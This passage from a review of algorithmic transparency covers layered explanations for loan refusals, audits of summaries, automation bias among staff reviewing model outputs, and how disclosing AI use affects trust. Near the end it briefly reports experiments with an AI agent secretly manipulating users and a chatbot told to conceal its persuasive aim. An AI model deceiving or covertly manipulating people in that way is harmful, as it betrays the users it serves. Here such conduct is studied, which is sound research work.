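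Each figure comes from about 50 people and could easily be off by more than ten percentage points. The telemarketing result is also uncertain because some policies were so vague that "the policy does not say" was arguably a correct answer, and counting it as correct changes whether the difference between formats is statistically significant. The cookie question doesn't have this ambiguity, and readers of the layered versions did worse on it for all three companies.

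People also rated the layered policies as easier to understand, by 4.8 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. This should worry the lender, because an applicant can find a letter clear and still misunderstand the decision. For example, an applicant who wonders whether a late phone bill counted against them, and finds nothing about phone bills in the letter, may wrongly conclude that it didn't count. A survey of applicants' satisfaction with the letter would not reveal this mistake.

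The same research group later tested more formats on 789 people, according to IGERT's *Standardized format for privacy policies*. Crompton (2010) reports in *Better Formats for Privacy Notices* that the group concluded a standard table modelled on food labels was best. This suggests a lender might do more good by improving a single page than by adding another layer beneath it.

People who have just been refused a loan have a stronger reason to read past the first layer than people shown a privacy policy, since few care what a website does with cookies. Newer research on algorithms doesn't yet show how many of them would read further. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes one study in which people benefited from seeing simplified feedback first. Another suggested that people understand a system more accurately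 if they get a general explanation before detailed ones about individual cases. Both findings support putting the simple version first, but they don't show that people go on to read the rest unprompted.

*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) comes closer, because its researchers logged how people used a tool for assessing whether an algorithm is fair. Some participants rushed through the tutorial and ignored the explanations available by hovering or clicking. Others explored everything, including the pages of additional analysis. How much people hovered and clicked did not correlate with how well they understood the tool. The researchers suggest that this is because curious people and confused people both keep opening explanations. A lender therefore can't treat the number of clicks on "more details" as a measure of understanding.

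People may also prefer to know less than they need. *Explainable agency* (2024) tested explanations of different lengths, measured by the number of causes given, on 123 members of the public. Participants didn't need or want every cause behind the system's conclusion, and they judged explanations by how well the causes fitted together. This supports short summaries, although applicants can't tell that a reason has been left out if nobody has told them about it.

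Designers still propose layers before testing them. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) outlines a system that would start with a plain-language summary, then show which parts of a review influenced the result, and offer ranked factors to anyone who asks. The paper does not test whether this helps, leaving that to future work.

Evidence on the British register is similarly thin. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* reports that citizens whom the government consulted while designing the register wanted the information to be easy to find and digest. But the research behind the standard also found that the public might not actively look for such information, according to Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*. The UK government's *Working in the open* lists a March 2026 evaluation of how well the records increase public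 understanding and trust, but gives no results. It describes the method as an analysis of the published records, which can show whether a record is clear, but evaluators would have to ask readers to find out whether they understood it.

### Who checks the summary?

If most people stop at the summary, its author has a lot of power. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, distinguish *disclosure*, in which outsiders see original documents or data, from *communication*, in which an organisation describes material it keeps hidden. They object that in communication the organisation decides what to reveal, has a stake in the impression it makes, and faces no outside check on its accuracy. One of their examples is the European Central Bank. Pressed to be more open, it argued that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it, and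 it resisted releasing the raw material.

Layers don't answer this objection if nobody outside the organisation can read the lower ones. The lender's summary might describe the model as "regularly tested for fairness" when the technical documentation records one test, three years ago, that found a problem. Every applicant would read the summary, but only the lender's staff could check it against the documentation. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) applies the argument to public registers, where the body that writes an entry is typically the one that uses the system, and no independent party has to verify the entry.

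Defenders of summaries reply that original documents inform very few people. Busuioc and colleagues quote de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, who compare searching through full disclosure to looking for a needle in a haystack. The privacy experiment supports this reply, since most readers apparently didn't reach an ordinary web page of legal text, let alone a model's source code.

Busuioc and colleagues accept that most citizens won't understand a system from its documents, but argue that journalists, regulators, researchers and campaign groups can read them on citizens' behalf and raise the alarm. When a company keeps its model secret, these specialists have to reconstruct it from the outside, which is slow and imprecise, and many will never try.

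The reply about needles and haystacks is right about who reads the documents, but it also makes the objection more pressing, because a false statement in a summary that everyone relies on misleads nearly everyone. A single competent reader can correct the statement if they can see the underlying documents. So for public layers, it doesn't matter much that few people read the technical documentation, as long as someone does.

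This defence is weaker for the letter explaining an individual refusal, because a journalist can't normally see it. The lender could send thousands of letters that give "short credit history" as the main reason when the model had relied more on postcodes. Each applicant would see only one plausible letter, and nobody outside the lender could find the pattern without many of the letters and access to the model.

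The lower layers also need to contain information that specialists can use. Peljto and colleagues cite research by Nieuwenhuizen in the Netherlands, in which oversight bodies and campaign groups found entries in algorithm registers of limited use. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights. The same research found that registers had a benefit that doesn't depend on readers, because filling in an entry made officials consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks.

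### Tying the layers together

The simplest improvement is to link register entries to a *model card*, a standard document that describes a machine-learning model, or a *datasheet*, which does the same for a dataset. Peljto and colleagues found that neither the Dutch national template for register entries nor the one shared by Eurocities, a network of European cities, has a field for attaching either document. With such a field, general readers could use the entry and specialists could go on to the model card.

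A link lets readers compare two layers, but the layers may still disagree. Generating the summary from the layer beneath it would help keep them consistent. In their 2009 privacy experiment, McDonald and colleagues tested layered notices alongside Privacy Finder, a tool that automatically produced standard summaries from policies that companies had written in a machine-readable format. The format required companies to declare whether they used telemarketing, and 61% of Privacy Finder's readers answered the question about telemarketing correctly, compared with 39% of those who read ordinary policies.

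Privacy Finder also shows two ways generated summaries can fail. Companies could add text that contradicted the summary. One wrote that it did "not currently support telemarketing" directly above an automatic statement that it might contact people by phone to sell things. The declarations in the machine-readable policy could also be wrong, and the summary would repeat the errors. Crompton, a former Australian privacy commissioner, remarked that most websites ignored or abused the format.

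The software that makes each loan decision could also fill in the figures and reasons in the letter, after rerunning the application to confirm that lower card balances would have changed the result. The 10% cut-off in the public summary could come from the same settings file that the model uses, so if managers lowered it to 8%, the summary would change the same day. Staff could still edit the wording, but not the figures or reasons.

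The layers also have to describe the same version of the model. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* warns that even comprehensive documentation can mislead if it describes a version the organisation no longer uses. Lorenz's proposal for a German national register, as summarised by Peljto and colleagues, would put a date and version on every piece of information. If an applicant was refused in March and complained in September, a lender that did this could provide the documentation that applied in March.

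An independent auditor still has to check that the documentation is true. With confidential access, the auditor could pick letters at random, rerun each application on the model version that produced the decision, and see whether the change described in the letter would have led to approval. This needn't take many letters. If 5% of them gave false advice, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of these about 95% of the time, since $1-0.95^{60}\approx 0.95$. The auditor could also recalculate the error rates in the technical documentation and compare them with any claims in the summary.

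An auditor can confirm that a summary is accurate without knowing whether it covers what readers need. McDonald and colleagues concluded that a layered notice effectively hides information unless its author can identify every topic readers care about and fit them all on one page. The lender could find out what its page lacks by giving the letter and the summary to a few dozen people and asking them, for example, whether a late phone bill could have counted against them. If most people get a question wrong, the correct answer belongs in the letter.

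## Do explanations help staff notice when a system is wrong?

A loan officer with the power to overrule the model may see the 14% estimate and its main reasons before the applicant does. A right to human review does little to protect applicants unless reviewers can tell a bad output from a good one. Researchers use the term *appropriate reliance* for following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. A common cause of over-reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are good reasons to doubt it.

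Suppose staff handle 100 yes-or-no cases and the system is right in 80 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 12 | 18 |
| All outputs accepted | 84 | 96 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 8 | 2 |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 80 |

Each case has only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong output produces the right one. Staff therefore get 72 + 8 = 80 cases right without explanations and 78 + 2 = 80 with them, the same total as if they had accepted every output unread. With explanations, they catch only 2 errors instead of 8, but the number of outputs they accept rises from 84 to 96, so a manager who looked only at acceptance might think the explanations had worked.

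The accuracy figures balance only because the system is right 80% of the time. Explanations raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the system was right (6 more cases out of 80) and lowered it by 30 points when it was wrong (6 fewer out of 20). If staff behaved in the same way with a system that is right in a share $p$ of cases, the overall change in points would be

$$7.5p-30(1-p)$$

This is a gain of 3.75 points for a system that is right 90% of the time and a loss of 3.75 points for one that is right 70% of the time. An experiment can therefore make explanations look good just by using a system that is rarely wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme case. Its participants received only correct advice, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have improved their accuracy.

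*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model and found much the same pattern as in the table. The explanations made people rely more on the system's predictions but did not meaningfully improve accuracy. People who saw only the predictions were already fairly discerning, following right ones more often than wrong ones. Persuasive explanations also slowed decisions.

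### What would the officer have decided alone?

The table doesn't show how often the system changed anyone's mind. When given no explanations, staff accepted 12 wrong outputs, but they might have made 7 of the same mistakes unaided, in which case the system misled them only 5 times. To find out, researchers ask people to decide first, then show them the system's advice and let them revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this method. Researchers can then measure separately how often people keep a correct first decision when the advice is wrong and how often they give up a wrong one when the advice is right.

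Asking staff whether they trust the system is easier but much less informative. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system simply because it agrees with them. Opinions about explanations can mislead too. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patient cases. An AI system's suggestions shifted their doses, but adding a simple explanation did not increase the effect. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to whether the explanations had changed what they prescribed.

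### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments testing whether people who can see how a model works notice its mistakes. About 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everybody got the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

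Most of the apartments were ordinary, but one had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and another, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced both too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Anyone who saw the formula could, in principle, have worked this out.

Participants who saw the simple formula predicted the model's prices most accurately, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions, even though following it would have improved their estimates. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave similar results.

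Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, in which people were so busy with the formula that they missed unusual apartments. In the fourth experiment they added a note flagging these apartments as unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. The researchers had also changed the order of the apartments and shortened the training, so the early estimates may not fully explain the improvement.

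### Chest X-rays and a biased model

The apartment experiments used members of the public, who might miss mistakes that a professional would catch. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI and six with it. In three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model.

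According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an X-ray a model relied on. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

| What clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
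|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped somewhat or done slight harm, but they are very unlikely to have recovered most of the loss. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the bright patch lay over bone, remember that bone density isn't a sign of pneumonia, and discount the prediction. A loan officer looking at a chart of SHAP values would face a similar task if the longest bar were labelled "postcode". A plain sentence such as "this patient's age raised the score" might have worked better, but Jabbour and colleagues tested only heatmaps.

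### Fluent reasons for wrong answers

Research since then has mostly found that explanations bring small average benefits. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of many experiments. People did better with an explained system than with no system, but only slightly better than with the system's predictions alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself.

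A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a visual explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive…*, which deals with tasks such as predicting whether somebody will repay a loan, calls the evidence on explanations based on input features inconclusive.

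Large effects in opposite directions can average out to near zero. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes research published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which explanations from a language model increased people's confidence even when the model was wrong. Clinicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people and did best when they saw the prediction with no explanation. Digital Health Insights gives figures for lay participants in what seems to be the same study. Explanations improved their accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanation and by 14.6% with the prediction alone.

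Someone could also exploit this effect on purpose. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong, with explanations designed to make them convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on. About 65% of the time they named the explanation, and they then rated wrong answers 4.53 on average and right ones 4.59, a difference that could be due to chance. When they relied on their own knowledge, they rated wrong answers 4.47 and right ones 5.76.

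Fan and colleagues measured stated trust, which may differ from what people would do, and they removed the least convincing explanations before the experiment began. The result should still concern the lender, because a loan officer is most likely to need an explanation when they know little about the kind of case, which is also when they are least able to judge the explanation.

### Showing the record as well as the reason

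An explanation can show how a model used a fact without helping staff check whether the fact is true. In the earlier example of a file containing a namesake's two missed payments, the officer's screen might show "missed payments: +5 points". If the model did add 5 points for them, the officer has no reason to object. If the screen also shows the two entries from the credit file, with the date of birth and address on each, the officer can see that they describe a different person.

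Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use both in *Show me the evidence*. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict, how certain the AI was, and two documents it had drawn on. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false, and one of the documents showed that the claim misrepresented a professor who had been writing about badly placed windmills. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

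One group of participants saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the certainty score. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The explanations made no significant difference to these rates.

Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that linked to outside websites, people followed the links 10% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that putting the documents on the same screen made checking easier. A lender could do the same with credit records, so that an officer doesn't have to log in to a second system.

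The experiment doesn't prove that the documents made people more discerning, because every group had them. Participants accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts, and those who trusted the AI more tended to use the documents less. Explanations may also have discouraged checking, since 83% of the group without explanations opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the other two groups. Documents can also persuade people for bad reasons. Warren and colleagues had removed the sources' names, and some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

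Records also can't expose a bad rule, such as the one about applying at three in the morning, because they would only confirm that the applicant applied then. The officer needs the model's reason to discover that the time affected the model's output. A sensible screen would therefore show both, with each reason next to the file entry it refers to.

### When explanations do help

Explanations seem most likely to help when people can compare them with something they can see or already know. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, asked 4,302 online participants to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. Participants could read the report itself, which may be why the result is better than for heatmaps. Some participants in the fact-checking study also said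 that reading the AI's explanation helped them spot errors in its logic.

HospiMedica reports that people relied on the AI more when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions and *cognitive forcing*, such as making people decide before they see the AI's advice, among the methods that improved appropriate reliance. They found no effect from showing the AI's uncertainty or from explanations based on input features or similar examples. Each of their findings rests on a few studies and is therefore tentative.

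With cognitive forcing, the lender's officer would read the application and record a provisional decision before seeing the 14%. That takes time, and an officer with 60 files to finish by five o'clock may start entering "decline" without reading them. The lender could require the extra step only for unusual applications, just as the note about odd apartments directed attention to the cases where the model was likely to fail. A general warning takes even less time, and according to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, telling people that an AI can make mistakes makes them less likely to absorb its bias.

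### From paid volunteers to loan officers

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied on lay participants, and seven used a simulated system instead of a real one. Experienced staff could do better or worse than a volunteer who spends half an hour on unfamiliar questions. A loan officer, for example, might catch more errors because they know what a normal application looks like and can phone the applicant about a strange entry. But they might also be more reluctant to overrule the model, since they may have to justify every override to a manager but not their decisions to agree.

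Experiments with professionals leave out some of this pressure too. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, no patient was harmed if a clinician got a case wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that an editorial published with the study predicted that time pressure on clinicians would make automation bias worse. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) could combine only three results on time, which showed no clear saving or loss. They call for trials in real workflows and for screens that help people check the AI's output.

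Wrong outputs are also far more common in experiments than most employers would tolerate. They made up half the verdicts in the fact-checking study and three-quarters of the answers in Fan and colleagues' study. An officer who has seen 200 sound estimates in a row may well stop looking for a bad one, and a session of eight or forty questions is too short to show this.

Most experiments also cannot show whether people learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies and found that only ten had conditions in which participants found out how their cases turned out. None had varied this feedback to measure its effect. Such feedback is particularly hard to get in lending. If a loan officer approves a bad loan, the default eventually shows up in the accounts. But a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the officer may never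 discover that the refusal was a mistake.

A lender can fill some of these gaps by testing its own staff. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring both whether people recover from a system's errors and how confident they feel. The lender could copy old files, insert another person's missed payments into some of them, and mix the copies into the normal day's work, without sending out any letters as a result. Randomly chosen officers would see only the model's reasons, while the others would also see the credit records.

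The test would need many planted errors. If officers caught 8 out of 20, the catch rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, since $1.96\sqrt{0.4\times 0.6/20}\approx 0.21$. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the margin would fall to about 7 points. The lender would also have to count the sound outputs that officers overturned, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

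## Does disclosing the use of AI make people trust an organisation more?

In most experiments so far, people have trusted a person or an organisation less after learning that it used AI, although supporters of algorithmic transparency often expect transparency to build trust.

Researchers mean different things by trust. Many measure stated trust, for example by asking people to rate a lender from 1 to 7. Others watch what people do. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank and measured how far customers followed investment advice from AI alone or from AI and a human adviser together. Neither measure shows whether an organisation deserves trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) calls trust "calibrated" when it matches what AI can reliably do. A refused applicant might rate the lender 2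 out of 7 but apply again next month because nobody else will consider them. They might also underestimate the lender's model, which predicts defaults very well.

### The penalty for admitting it

The best-known evidence comes from *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, participants had less trust in people or firms that disclosed using AI than in those that didn't. Trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, by 18% when investors saw that a firm's advertisements disclosed AI use, and by 20% when a graphic designer told clients about using AI (Ober, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, 2025).

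Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. It made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss of trust was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. Trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the use of AI, for instance with an AI detector.

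All of this is about disclosing only that somebody used AI. For the lender, it applies to the one-line notice ("We use an automated system to help us decide on loan applications") and much less to the letter that explains a refusal.

### Why people mark AI users down

Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), trace the trust penalty to legitimacy, the sense that someone is acting properly for the setting. They think people first notice that using AI is unusual for the job, which leads them to question whether the person who used it is committed to the work and whether the result reflects that person's own judgment.

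In one experiment, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. One group learned that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, while the other saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who hadn't seen the disclosure would be more trusting about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure had no effect.

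With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.8 points, although a replication found the same pattern. The percentage change also depends on how the scale is numbered. A fall from 2.81 to 2.38 is 15%, but if the researchers had started the same scale one point lower, the fall would be from 1.81 to 1.38, which is 24%. Neither percentage is the share of employees who would quit.

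Both groups read the same letter, so its quality can't explain the difference. The group that saw the disclosure also rated the director as less typical, less committed and less authentic, as the theory predicts. But Schilke and Reimann measured these opinions without manipulating them, so the experiment can't show whether the opinions or the distrust came first. Someone who distrusts the director for any reason will probably also call him uncommitted.

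Their earlier evidence for the three concerns is weaker because the questions largely suggested the answers. They asked 130 people about a human resources manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates, and 76 had misgivings. When asked whether her conduct was sincere, those 76 mostly wrote about authenticity, and when asked whether she was doing her job properly, they wrote about commitment.

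The theory does fit some evidence on behaviour. Patil and Rice (2026) analysed eight studies of advertising, including data from Meta, and found that disclosing AI lowered the share of people who clicked on an ad by 2.23 percentage points, according to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*. This was apparently because people took the ad for low-effort work. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the ad emphasised the efficiency of machines. In 2019, Luo and colleagues found a much larger effect. Purchases fell by over 79% if customers learned that the seller was an AI, according to *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026).

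By this reasoning, a lender would risk losing more trust by admitting that a language model wrote its refusal letter than by admitting that a model scored the application. People may expect a human to write bad news, but many already assume that software does the scoring. In Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) of 4,073 American adults, 52% thought financial companies were using AI to approve and reject applications for credit.

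### Will the penalty fade?

If people penalise AI because it is unusual, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes normal. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested this with 447 software engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to generate code. They asked the engineers to review four pieces of code, each with a randomly assigned label stating whether its author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer.

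Telling Microsoft engineers that a programmer had used AI had no detectable effect on their ratings of the code or of the programmer's competence. The results rule out a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI 9% less competent. At that company, too, reviewers who used AI themselves imposed almost no penalty. The Microsoft engineers rated the same code higher when the label said a senior engineer had written it, so they weren't ignoring the labels.

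The engineers may have overlooked the line about AI, though, which appeared in the description of the change. Butler and colleagues didn't ask each engineer whether they had noticed it. The engineers also rated competence, which isn't quite trust, and they were judging colleagues who worked the same way they did.

Reimann told Ober that even frequent users of AI had less trust in people who disclosed using it. Consumer Reports found that people who used AI chatbots were far more likely than others to be very comfortable with AI that gives driving directions (47% against 25%). For an algorithm that sets insurance premiums from data collected by a car, the figures were 6% and 4%. Familiarity with AI seems to make people little more comfortable with a company using it to make decisions about them.

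No experiment described here followed the same people for long enough to show whether the penalty fades. Participants typically met a stranger or an invented company, read one disclosure and gave their ratings soon afterwards. Somebody who has banked with the same lender for ten years has more than a disclosure to judge it by. The experiments reviewed in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* drew only on American, Dutch and British samples. Evidence on public agencies is scarcer than evidence on firms, and some of the behavioural measures, such as cancelling a subscription, have no equivalent for someone claiming benefits.

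### One line or a full paragraph?

If a bare notice lowers trust, a more detailed one might restore it. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* with 40 people recruited around a research campus. Everyone first read four news articles with no disclosure. They then read eight more, over two sessions, with either a one-line disclosure that AI had helped or a paragraph containing a description of the steps AI had carried out, a statement that a human editor had checked the article, and an address for reporting errors.

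| | No disclosure | One line | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Chose to check the source | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Chose to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Only the paragraph-long disclosure appeared to reduce trust. The drop in article ratings came entirely from lifestyle news, while ratings of political articles barely changed. The overall drop in subscriptions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059) and was significant only when the articles relied heavily on AI. Readers checked sources more with both kinds of disclosure. The researchers had planned to treat this as a sign of distrust, but in interviews readers most often said they checked sources out of interest in the topic.

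Prajod and colleagues based these results on 34 people, after excluding six who hadn't noticed or read at least one disclosure. The effect on ordinary readers may be smaller, because a notice can't lower the trust of someone who doesn't read it. The articles without a disclosure always came first, so tiredness or boredom could account for some of the later drop. The two disclosures also differed in the uses of AI they mentioned. For lightly edited articles, the one-line version mentioned "an extra layer to the editing process", while the paragraph mentioned structuring, language and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers of the paragraph may have trusted the outlet less because they had learned that it used AI for more things.

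Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* suggests the opposite about detailed disclosures. The organisation, which helps newsrooms build trust, ran an experiment with Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota on a broader sample of Americans. People had more confidence in a news organisation when its label also explained how and why it had used AI and said that a human had reviewed the work. Even so, confidence was highest when there was no label or when the label said that nobody had used AI. In a second experiment, disclosing that AI had translated an article made almost no difference.

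Ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland also put labels disclosing the use of AI on real stories and invited readers to answer a survey about it. Of those who did, 42% said the label made them less likely to trust the story, while 30% said it made them more likely to. Because these readers chose to respond, they probably held stronger opinions about AI than most.

People ask for disclosure even though it lowers their trust. In the campus study, 22 of the 34 readers preferred the paragraph, and most of those who preferred one line wanted a way to open further details. In the Consumer Reports survey, 74% strongly agreed that financial companies should tell them when AI is involved. It is reasonable to want information that may lower your trust, just as diners want to see a restaurant's hygiene rating even though some will leave after seeing it.

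Trusting News suggests that a disclosure readers have to click on could be a good compromise, since it wouldn't attract unwanted attention. But in its own test, only 44% of people noticed labels that appeared on hover, compared with more than 80% for labels beside or below the article. If a lender hid its notice behind an icon and its ratings didn't fall, that would most likely be because applicants hadn't seen the notice.

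### Explaining a disappointing result

Fewer experiments test what happens to trust when an organisation explains a decision. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied 103 people on an online course who marked each other's essays. Software adjusted the marks to correct for harsh, generous or inaccurate graders. Each learner also marked their own essay, so Kizilcec could tell who had received a lower grade than they expected. Kizilcec randomly assigned learners to see one of three amounts of information, then combined their answers to questions about the grading into a trust score from 0 to 6.

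| What learners saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The final grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the software adjusted it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| All of this, plus each peer's mark and the adjustment | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system more when they saw how it worked, but less again when they also saw the individual marks. Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for "not too little and not too much" transparency. With the explanation of the procedure, disappointed learners trusted the system as much as the others did, partly because their own trust was 0.70 points higher than without it and partly because the others' trust was 0.48 points lower. The groups averaged only 17 people each, so chance could account for much of either difference, though the overall pattern was statistically significant.

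Kizilcec suggests that the drop in the last row occurred because the extra figures confused people, who did report understanding the system less well, or because the figures drew attention back to the bad grade. The figures may also have given people good reason to think the grading unreliable, as marks of 9, 8 and 4 from three peers would. A refused loan applicant would react in much the same way on learning that 10 of 25 versions of the lender's model would have approved the loan.

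Explanations can also divide people. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) explained to users how an emotion-detection system worked. Some users then thought the system was more accurate and others thought it was less accurate, a split that an average would have hidden.

The finding about disappointed learners is the most relevant to a lender, because people seldom ask for an explanation of a loan they got. Surveys that ignore the outcome of the decision can therefore mislead. Consumer Reports found that only 20% of Americans would be comfortable with AI that approves or denies mortgages, yet among those who had experienced an automated credit decision themselves, 37% felt positive about it and 34% felt negative. These figures don't show that experience makes people more comfortable, because many of those who felt positive may have been approved,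 and a credit card is a smaller matter than a mortgage.

### When trust ought to fall

An honest organisation can lose trust unfairly when it discloses its use of AI. The dismissed warehouse worker's letter was the same whether or not ChatGPT had drafted it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes work by Zhu and colleagues, who found that people rated identical texts far more positively when they were labelled "Human" rather than "AI". In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label made correct scientific information less credible. A lender whose model predicts defaults better than its loan officers do could lose applicants' trust by telling them about the model.

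A fall in trust can also correct a mistake. Students who assumed that their professor had read their essays closely were trusting something that hadn't happened. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people dealt with an AI agent that was secretly trying to manipulate them. Those who were shown its tactics rated its good intentions at 3.51, while those who weren't rated them at 5.02, and the lower rating was more accurate. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in Britain in July 2026 with a chatbot that argued for an assigned position. It persuaded people less when they could read its instructions, which included one to conceal its aim.

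In these two experiments, unlike the others, people learned something about the particular system and not only that it was AI. Suppose one lender's model sorts applicants correctly 95% of the time and another's 70%, while the public believes that both are right 90% of the time. Both lenders then announce that they use AI, and the public's estimate for each model drops to 80%. That estimate is now closer to the truth for the second lender (10 points out instead of 20) but further from it for the first (15 points out instead of 5), so the average error is still 12.5 points. Publishing each model's error rate could have raised trust in the first lender and lowered it in the second, which a statement that both lenders can truthfully make cannot do.

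A rise in trust needs the same scrutiny. The paragraph that reassured Kizilcec's disappointed learners described a procedure for making grades fairer, but they could not check that the procedure worked. The paragraph would presumably have reassured them just as much if the software had adjusted the grades badly. To find out whether disclosure improves people's judgment, researchers have to vary the quality of the work as well as the label, as Lin and Zhang did by using both true and false information.

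### The temptation to say nothing

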